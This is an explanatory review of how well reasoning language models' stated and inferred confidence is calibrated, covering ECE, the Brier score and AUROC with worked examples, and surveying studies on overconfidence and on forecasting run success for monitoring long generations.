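# Calibration of reasoning models' confidence, and what the Brier score misses when long generations are monitored

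## Confidence, calibration and forecasts of a model's success

A language model's confidence is an estimated probability that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match outcomes, so about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence should be right. Weather forecasters have worked on calibration for a century. A newer form of the problem arises with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before the final answer. This text can be tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which leaves time to estimate the probability of success before the model finishes and to act on the estimate.

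### What a reasoning model does, and why anyone wants a forecast

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how to train such a model. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote sixteen complete outputs, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. A program rewarded outputs for a correct answer, which it checked against the known answer or by running the code on test cases, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. Reinforcement learning then made the outputs with higher rewards more likely. During training, the outputs grew longer, and the model began to check its own steps and try other approaches. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

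That reward did not depend on confidence. A wrong answer received the same reward whether the text before it sounded hesitant or confident, so this kind of training does not guarantee that a probability the model writes down will indicate how likely its answer is to be correct.

An attempt is one complete run of a model on one problem, and it ends in success or failure. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A prefix is the part of an attempt generated so far. A monitor is a system that reads the attempt as it grows and may raise an alarm or stop the attempt.

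The main reason for monitoring is that a failed run uses up time and tokens before anyone knows it has failed. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, cite failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven frameworks for agents, meaning language models that work through a task in many steps using tools. With an early and accurate forecast, an operator could end the run, ask a person for help or switch the agent to another strategy. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, list sorting outputs for human review as another use.

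### Stated and inferred confidence

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in its output, usually because the prompt asks for one. It is practical because it requires no access to the model's internals. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on factual questions. They could use token probabilities for comparison only with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They treat stated confidence as a signal to test and do not assume that it faithfully reflects the model's internal uncertainty.

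Inferred confidence is a probability or score that someone computes from token probabilities, internal activations or the agreement between several samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that uses token probabilities. When the output has reached the "0." at the start of the model's stated confidence, the method takes the probabilities of the ten possible next digits and rescales them to add up to 1. It then uses them to compute a weighted average, counting each digit as the middle of its range (8 counts as 0.85). If the digit 8 has probability 0.7 and the digit 6 has 0.3, the inferred confidence is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.79, whereas the written text would show only one of the two digits.

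In the same work, the agreement-based method samples several answers, keeps the most common one and averages the stated confidence of the samples that gave it, so stated and inferred confidence are not always clearly separate. The usual tool for inferring confidence from activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict success from the network's internal values.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that token probabilities concern the next token, not the correctness of the answer. A model may assign similar probabilities to "so" and "thus" and still be fully confident in the result.

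### Before, during and after the reasoning

Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's confidence before reasoning, P(correct | prompt), from its confidence in the finished answer, P(correct | prompt, reasoning, answer). If a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts, its confidence before reasoning should be 0.6 on every attempt, since nothing yet distinguishes them. Afterwards, its confidence would ideally be near 1 for the six correct answers and near 0 for the other four. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) made much the same distinction for earlier models. P(IK), for "I know", is a forecast from the question alone, while P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct.

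An online forecast lies between these two moments. It is an estimate, made during generation and from the prefix alone, that the attempt will succeed:

b_t = P(success | prefix up to t)

Song and colleagues allow the monitor at point t to use only what it can extract from the current prefix and whatever its designers fitted beforehand on other problems. It may not use later text or other finished samples of the same problem.

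*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) interprets an attempt's probability of success at t as the fraction of continuations that would succeed if the model continued many times from the same prefix. If 30 of 100 continuations succeed, the probability is about 0.3, and a forecast of 0.3 was not a mistake even if the original attempt succeeds. The probability should fall after a harmful step and rise after a useful discovery.

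An online forecast estimates the model's chance of eventual success, not whether its steps so far are correct. A prefix that contains an arithmetic slip may still have a good chance of success if the model usually catches such slips later.

A model can also state such a forecast directly. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) includes a prompt that contains a model's own partial reasoning. The model must estimate the probability that the conclusion will pass a strict verifier, using 0% for a fatal flaw, 1–49% for shaky reasoning and 51–99% for reasoning that looks sound. The estimate should be a finely graded number such as 87 or 23.

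### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a model has answered ten questions and stated a confidence for each.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so the base rate of success is 0.6.

A **calibration curve**, also called a reliability diagram, plots the observed success rate against the forecast probability. Here it has two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). Both lie below the diagonal, where perfect calibration would put them, so the model is overconfident.

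**Expected calibration error (ECE).** To turn the curve into one number, sort the forecasts into bins, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |success rate − average confidence|

With one bin for each confidence level, this is 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, where zero is the best possible score.

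The analyst chooses the bins, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow ones hold too few cases. In the example, a bin of five answers can have a success rate of 0.8 or 1 but not 0.9, so even a flawless forecaster would show some gap.

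The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can be computed without grouping forecasts into bins.

- Four right answers at 0.9: 4 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.04
- One wrong answer at 0.9: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- Two right answers at 0.6: 2 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.32
- Three wrong answers at 0.6: 3 × (0.6 − 0)² = 1.08

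The squared errors sum to 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. More than a third of the total comes from the single wrong answer at 0.9, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the real chance of success is 0.6, a report of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, and a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.40.

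**AUROC.** The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but the useful definition, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out for radiologists, is about pairs. Pick a random success and a random failure. The AUROC is the chance that the success received the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs:

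- Right at 0.9 against wrong at 0.6: 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, all in the correct order, 12 points
- Right at 0.9 against wrong at 0.9: 4 × 1 = 4 ties, 2 points
- Right at 0.6 against wrong at 0.6: 2 × 3 = 6 ties, 3 points
- Right at 0.6 against wrong at 0.9: 2 × 1 = 2 pairs in the wrong order, 0 points

That makes 17 points out of 24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The differences between the measures come out when the outcomes stay as they are and only the forecasts change.

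| Forecasts for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (the observed rates) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer (the base rate) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Correcting the overconfidence removes the calibration error and improves the Brier score, but leaves the AUROC unchanged because the answers keep the same order. The constant forecast has a perfect ECE but does not help find the wrong answers, a weakness of ECE that Finlay and colleagues also mention. The Brier score ranks the constant forecast last of the three, though only narrowly, at 0.24 against 0.225. It can do so because it responds both to calibration and to how well the forecasts separate successes from failures.

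### From rain to language models

Comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies began in meteorology. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce a table from 1920 in which Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried his score on ten forecasts of rain or no rain. They scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30%, the share of occasions on which it rained, scored 0.42. He added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The usual version for two outcomes is half of that.

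In 2017, Guo and colleagues used reliability diagrams and the ECE, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Naeini and others, to test the large neural networks of the time. They found these networks poorly calibrated, although smaller and older ones had been well calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues applied calibration charts, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together to language models, whose answers were short by today's standards.

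### Two questions

Whether reasoning models' confidence is calibrated is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether the confidence is stated or inferred, how hard the problem is, and how the model was trained.

The other question is whether a forecast with a good calibration figure or Brier score makes a useful monitor. Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster uses each probability. He thought forecasts near 0 or 1 were generally the most useful.

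Even extreme and accurate forecasts may not be enough for monitoring long attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. Suppose a forecaster who never looks at the attempts assigns 0.9 to every run of the easier task and 0.1 to every run of the harder one. The ECE is 0, the Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast at the base rate, and the AUROC over all twenty runs is 0.90. Yet within either task every run has the same forecast, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the forecasts don't help an operator decide which of the ten runs to stop. They could still help the operator choose which task to give to a stronger model. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) makes the same point about chains of reasoning: a high score over many problems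 may reflect differences between the problems rather than between the attempts.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) follows agents at eleven points from the start of a run to its end. The mean AUROC of their stated confidence is 0.85 at the final step, which is too late to stop the run early.

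## The view that reasoning improves stated confidence

Several researchers argue that models state their confidence more accurately after reasoning at length. A model that has reached the same answer by two routes has better grounds for saying 90% than one that answered immediately. On this view, the model needs no training on its confidence, because long reasoning improves the stated number as a by-product.

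### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice tests.

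Every model received the same instructions to reason its way to an answer, review that reasoning to assess its confidence, and choose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Three of the reasoning models rarely did the review, so the researchers inserted an opening sentence that made them start it.

In 33 of the 36 pairings, the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. In the other three, the chat model had the higher AUROC but still had a worse Brier score. Yoon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the multiple-choice format. A chat model tended to give 95% confidence when its result was among the options, and 85% when it had to pick the nearest one. Those two levels ranked its answers fairly well, even though both were too high.

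The published tables contain a fourth exception, an ECE of 0.105 against 0.094 for one reasoning model on MMLU-Pro mathematics. The main results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are also identical to the third decimal on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. That leaves independent results for five models, which still support the same conclusion.

A model that nearly always states high confidence will look better calibrated if it is right more often. The factual questions help rule out this explanation, because long reasoning barely changes accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on text written by DeepSeek-R1, was right 72.7% of the time. Yet the ECE was 0.129 for the chat model and 0.042 for the reasoning model, and the Brier scores were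 0.176 and 0.157. The AUROC differed much less, at 0.769 and 0.782. The chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges, while the reasoning model spread its answers more widely, though its confidence was seldom below 55%.

### Where the gain holds

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found a less uniform pattern. They compared chat models, models fine-tuned on reasoning text, and models that were also trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The table gives the ECE on competition mathematics (AIME) and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last column counts the questions the model declined to answer in SimpleQA and in FreshQA, a second factual set.

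| Model | ECE, AIME | ECE, SimpleQA | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.752 | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning text) | 0.240 | 0.702 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B (plus reinforcement learning) | 0.183 | 0.624 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 0.570 | 0.515 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.136 | 0.324 | 81 |

Much of the improvement in the mathematics column comes from higher accuracy, so it supports the view less strongly than it appears to. Qwen2.5-32B solved 9.7% of the AIME problems and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 65.7%. If both were overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy plus ECE gives their average confidence, which is about 85% for the first and 90% for the second. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed because accuracy rose far more than confidence did. The rise in AUROC from 0.695 to 0.813 is better evidence, since higher accuracy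 does not in itself improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

On SimpleQA, the smaller reasoning models were no better calibrated than the chat models. The ones trained only on reasoning text were worse, and they almost stopped saying "I don't know". The extra questions they attempted don't fully explain their worse calibration, because a gap remains on the factual questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models answered. Accuracy on those questions was about 17% for each model, but the ECE was 0.591 for the chat model and 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 improved on facts as well as on reasoning.

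Both studies compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the same chat model, so their different results on factual questions must come from the choice of questions or from how the researchers asked for confidence. SimpleQA is far harder than TriviaQA, and the format of the confidence request also matters. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. When Yoon and colleagues let the models state any probability instead of choosing from ten ranges, the reasoning model's advantage in calibration (ECE) almost vanished on TriviaQA (0.184 against 0.195) and reversed slightly on NonambigQA (0.380 against 0.374). Its advantage in ranking (AUROC) grew, to 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA.

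*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between the averages for chat and reasoning models on TriviaQA and two similar datasets. It suggests this is because short factual questions need little multi-step reasoning. That explanation is incomplete, because longer reasoning can improve confidence on such questions even when it does not improve the answers.

### Slow thinking

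Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to "slow thinking" (exploring alternative approaches, checking answers and backtracking). In one of their examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. It gives the correct answer, Cleisthenes, wherever the researchers interrupt its reasoning, but its confidence rises when it states a supporting fact, falls when it considers Pericles and rises again when it rejects him.

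To test whether this happens generally, they cut the reasoning chains off at each tenth of their length and made the model answer immediately. On the two factual datasets, the reasoning models' calibration and ranking mostly improved steadily as the chain got longer. The chat models showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse.

The researchers then edited the reasoning chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 made two of the edits, removing hedges such as "maybe" in one and alternatives and backtracking in the other. These are the results on TriviaQA.

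| Chain | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| No review of confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No chain at all | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives left accuracy unchanged but nearly quadrupled the ECE. Removing the explicit review of confidence made little difference. Without hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident, but its AUROC rose. It gave its confidence as either 95% or 65% almost every time, and most of the answers at 65% were wrong.

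The third edit kept only the text that supported the final answer, so the model read a one-sided case for its own conclusion and, unsurprisingly, became overconfident. The experiment shows that stated confidence depends on what the reasoning chain contains, but it cannot separate the benefit of exploring alternatives from the harm of hiding them.

Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by putting three examples of slow thinking in the prompts of ordinary chat models. With GLM-4 on TriviaQA, accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%, while the ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and the AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Two other chat models improved by smaller amounts. The benefit therefore does not require a model trained to reason. It also does not simply grow with length, since forcing reasoning models to continue past their natural stopping point brought no reliable gain.

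### What the stated number summarises

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) proposes a mechanism. A model might have an internal estimate of its reliability that it can report on request, or it might have to write out several possible answers and then judge how well they hold up. The second process would resemble inferring confidence from the agreement between samples, except that the answers would all appear within a single reasoning chain.

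The study tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions about facts and mathematics, and controlled how long it reasoned. If the model tried to stop early, the system added "Wait," and made it continue. When the model reached the limit, it had to answer and state a confidence.

Without reasoning, the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.56, barely above chance. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.80, and longer chains to as much as 0.88. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, which is still far too high. The result is therefore more about ranking than calibration. On the factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

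They then gave the chains to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed every candidate answer it found in a chain and estimated the probability that DeepSeek's model would choose each one. The more evenly these probabilities were spread, the lower the resulting confidence score. With chains of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's own stated confidence. The text thus contained almost all the information that separated right answers from wrong ones.

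If this is correct, a model's stated confidence largely summarises how well the alternatives held up in one chain of reasoning. Two attempts at the same problem could then warrant different confidence levels, which is what a monitor would need. But the stated confidence would also be high whenever the model overlooked the right alternative or tested several that shared the same false assumption.

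Podolak and Verma's evidence does not establish their further conclusion that the model has no internal confidence to report. The rank correlation between the reader's scores and the model's was only 0.57, so the two often disagreed about individual questions even though they were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that" could have helped the reader.

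*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. With reasoning suppressed, the chat model Gemma 3 27B still reached an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers found a representation of confidence in its internal activations just after the answer, before the model had to state a number. When they replaced those activations with ones from a question on which the model was less confident, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. They report supporting results from a reasoning model, Magistral Small. Models therefore seem to form an internal estimate of confidence, and a long chain of reasoning may improve stated confidence by giving that estimate more to draw on.

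This estimate also may not be purely about correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence. They later saw their answers again, with any reasoning, and chose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four non-reasoning models that chose from labelled levels of confidence, the difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Reasoning that rules out every rival answer would plausibly make a model willing to stand by its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

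### Attempts at the same question

If reasoning informs confidence, the two should be correlated even among attempts at a single problem. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in 15,282 reasoning chains from 15 models. One label, "confidence calibration", means that the certainty expressed in a chain fits the strength of its reasoning. It is a yes-or-no judgement about the text and involves no stated probabilities.

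The researchers generated eight attempts at each of 250 mathematics problems with two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. They then compared attempts with and without the label on the same problem, so difficulty cannot explain the differences they found. Attempts with the label were right more often, by 31 percentage points in the reasoning version and 52 in the chat version. Expressions of doubt made almost no difference in the reasoning version, which fits the earlier finding that a model can rank its answers well without hedging.

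To check whether the label merely marked correct answers, the researchers also examined lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Among text-only models, the label appeared on 3.4% of lucky guesses and 95.9% of chains with sound reasoning. They conclude that well-judged confidence reflects the quality of the reasoning, not just whether the answer is correct.

This test is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o assigned both labels, and a confident chain with bad reasoning automatically fails the definition of calibration. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer, and knowing whether a model was right probably influenced its calibration labels. It labeled only 0.6% of the text-only models' wrong answers as calibrated, although a wrong answer should qualify if the model reasoned weakly and expressed doubt. This influence would also inflate the within-question gap.

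Reasoning models did not receive the calibration label more often than chat models either. On the MATH-500 problems, reasoning models corrected themselves in 54.6% of chains, compared with 12.5% for chat models, but the label appeared in 66.1% of reasoning models' chains and 67.9% of chat models'. By this measure, more slow thinking did not improve how well the models judged their confidence, which is in tension with the results of Yoon and colleagues.

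### Larger models and longer chains

Most of these experiments used small models, and newer generations have since replaced the ones that Yoon, Podolak, Zeng and their colleagues tested in 2025. Two results suggest that stronger models may benefit more. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with model size, and DeepSeek-R1 improved on the factual questions where smaller reasoning models did not. Kumaran's results from newer models are a reason not to assume too confidently that this trend continues.

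The chains were also short compared with those a monitor would have to follow. Yoon and colleagues capped outputs at 4,096 tokens for factual questions and 8,192 for the rest. Zeng and colleagues allowed 32,000 and found that, on science questions, confidence and accuracy both fell as chains grew longer. Beyond about 10,000 tokens, however, the smaller models' confidence did not fall enough to match their accuracy, and their ECE rose modestly.

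## The view that reasoning models are overconfident

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than a chat model and still be far too confident. Several researchers have found in experiments that reasoning models are more confident than they are accurate, and that the gap is widest on hard problems, where an operator most needs a warning. Most of these studies measure how well calibrated reasoning models are, not whether they are better calibrated than chat models. The results therefore conflict less than it may seem with the finding of Yoon and colleagues that reasoning models are better calibrated than their chat counterparts in 33 of 36 pairings.

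### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models and six chat models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across all the questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

That nine-point gap is an average of very different results. The table gives the averages over the eleven models for the four sets in which they answered ordinary questions.

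| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school admission test) | 59% | 84% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% |

The models were about as confident on the logic puzzles as on the reading questions, although their accuracy on the two differed by some 35 points. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as tasks get harder, and they are underconfident on easy ones.

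Michael and colleagues favour an explanation based on regression to the mean. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on easy questions and 35% on hard ones, while its confidence is 80% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. It is then underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence matches its average accuracy of 65%. The same model would look overconfident on a test of mostly hard questions and underconfident on a test of mostly easy ones.

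On this account, no single adjustment will fix the forecasts. Subtracting nine points from every confidence would correct the overall average but make the models even more underconfident on the reading questions. Michael and colleagues don't think the explanation is complete, since a model may also lack relevant knowledge and have no sign that it is missing.

Only two of the five reasoning models were very overconfident on the logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right 42% and 45% of the time, with average confidence of 81% and 71%. The other three (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) solved at least 95% of the puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 was overconfident by four points and Gemini by one, while o3 was underconfident by 15. The prompt asked for no more than 100 words of reasoning, and the two Claude models scored not far above most of the chat models, so they may have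 reasoned much less than the other three. The puzzles were easy for those three. The results are therefore weak evidence of how confident a reasoning model is when long reasoning fails.

Models of the same type differed widely on another set, HaluEval. The researchers gave each model a ready-made answer, told it the answer was its own, and asked how confident it was. About 52% of the answers were right. o3's confidence averaged 54%, with an ECE of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%, with an ECE of 0.45.

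### LifeEval

Comparing question sets is a rough way to study difficulty, because the sets also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. For a man who has reached 80, a sensible guess is nearly certain to be within 20 years of the truth but usually isn't within one year.

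The hard-easy effect appeared here too. With a margin of one year, the eleven models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

Yet the comparison between the two types of model favours the view that reasoning helps.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
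| Real probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

In the fourth row, 0 means that confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and 1 means that it did not respond to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, scored 0.996. The reasoning models were not overconfident on average. Higher accuracy cannot explain their better calibration, because the reasoning and chat models guessed almost equally well.

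Some models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in fewer than 1% of those from the two Claude reasoning models. Among responses with no such signs, the ECE was 0.037 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4. The chat models' ECE ranged from 0.084 to 0.270, so memorisation doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

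A more serious limit is that the uncertainty in LifeEval is about the world, and a model can work out the probability as it would any other answer. To judge whether its own proof or program is correct, a model has to estimate how likely it is to have made a mistake, and it has no equivalent of a life table to work from.

### When high accuracy masks overconfidence

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from early 2025 on five sets of questions. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They usually stated a confidence between 90% and 100%.

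On two older multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, all four models were right more than 90% of the time and looked well calibrated. On harder tests, their confidence usually stayed above 85%, although their accuracy was much lower. A model whose confidence is always 92% has an ECE of 0.03 on a test where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.57 on one where it is right 35% of the time. A good ECE on an easy test may therefore mean only that the model's usual confidence happens to be close to its accuracy there.

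Mei and colleagues checked for this by correlating each model's accuracy with its ECE across the five sets. A model whose confidence follows its accuracy should show little correlation. The correlation was −1 for Gemini and nearly as strong for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that Claude's confidence responded somewhat more to difficulty. These figures are rough because each model has only five sets.

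Accuracy was lowest on SimpleQA, below 40% for every model. Zeng and colleagues also found smaller reasoning models badly calibrated on this set of difficult factual questions. A wrong answer there is usually a guess at a fact the model lacks, which is a different failure from an error in a long derivation. But the models were also overconfident on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that call for more reasoning, so overconfidence isn't confined to factual recall.

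### Does more reasoning make it worse?

Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose much more. This difference makes sense if further reasoning helps a model work out an answer but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The extra reasoning may instead produce more arguments for the model's guess and so raise its confidence.

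They then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Since accuracy on these is zero, the ECE equals the average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude, so more reasoning made o3-mini more confident in its mistakes. Whether its confidence became less useful for finding mistakes also depends on how much its confidence in right answers rose.

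The researchers had a fresh copy of each model look for flaws in the finished chain of reasoning and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. This improved the calibration of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) make a stronger claim against long reasoning in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. Their main test uses 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists rate their confidence in many findings as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers hid these ratings and asked models to predict them. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

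Without reasoning, the model predicted 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each figure has a sampling error of five to six points either way, so the early rise could be due to chance. The predicted labels were also too high, and on a numerical version of the scale the excess grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. In a similar test on how strongly experts believe that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

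Lacombe and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the model was estimating how sure a group of scientists were, not its own chance of being right. A model could pick "high confidence" for a statement about sea ice and assign only a 40% probability to that label being correct. The experiment shows that longer reasoning can lead a model to overrate the strength of scientific evidence, which would matter to someone using it to summarise research. It does not show that longer reasoning makes a model's confidence in its own answers less well calibrated.

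Web search raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the statements come word for word from published reports that print the label beside them, so the search may often have found the label itself.

### Newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in July 2026. Half of the questions require reasoning about objects in space or calculations with several steps. The others test recall and guessing. Some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and others for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. These are some of the results over all 200 questions.

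| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

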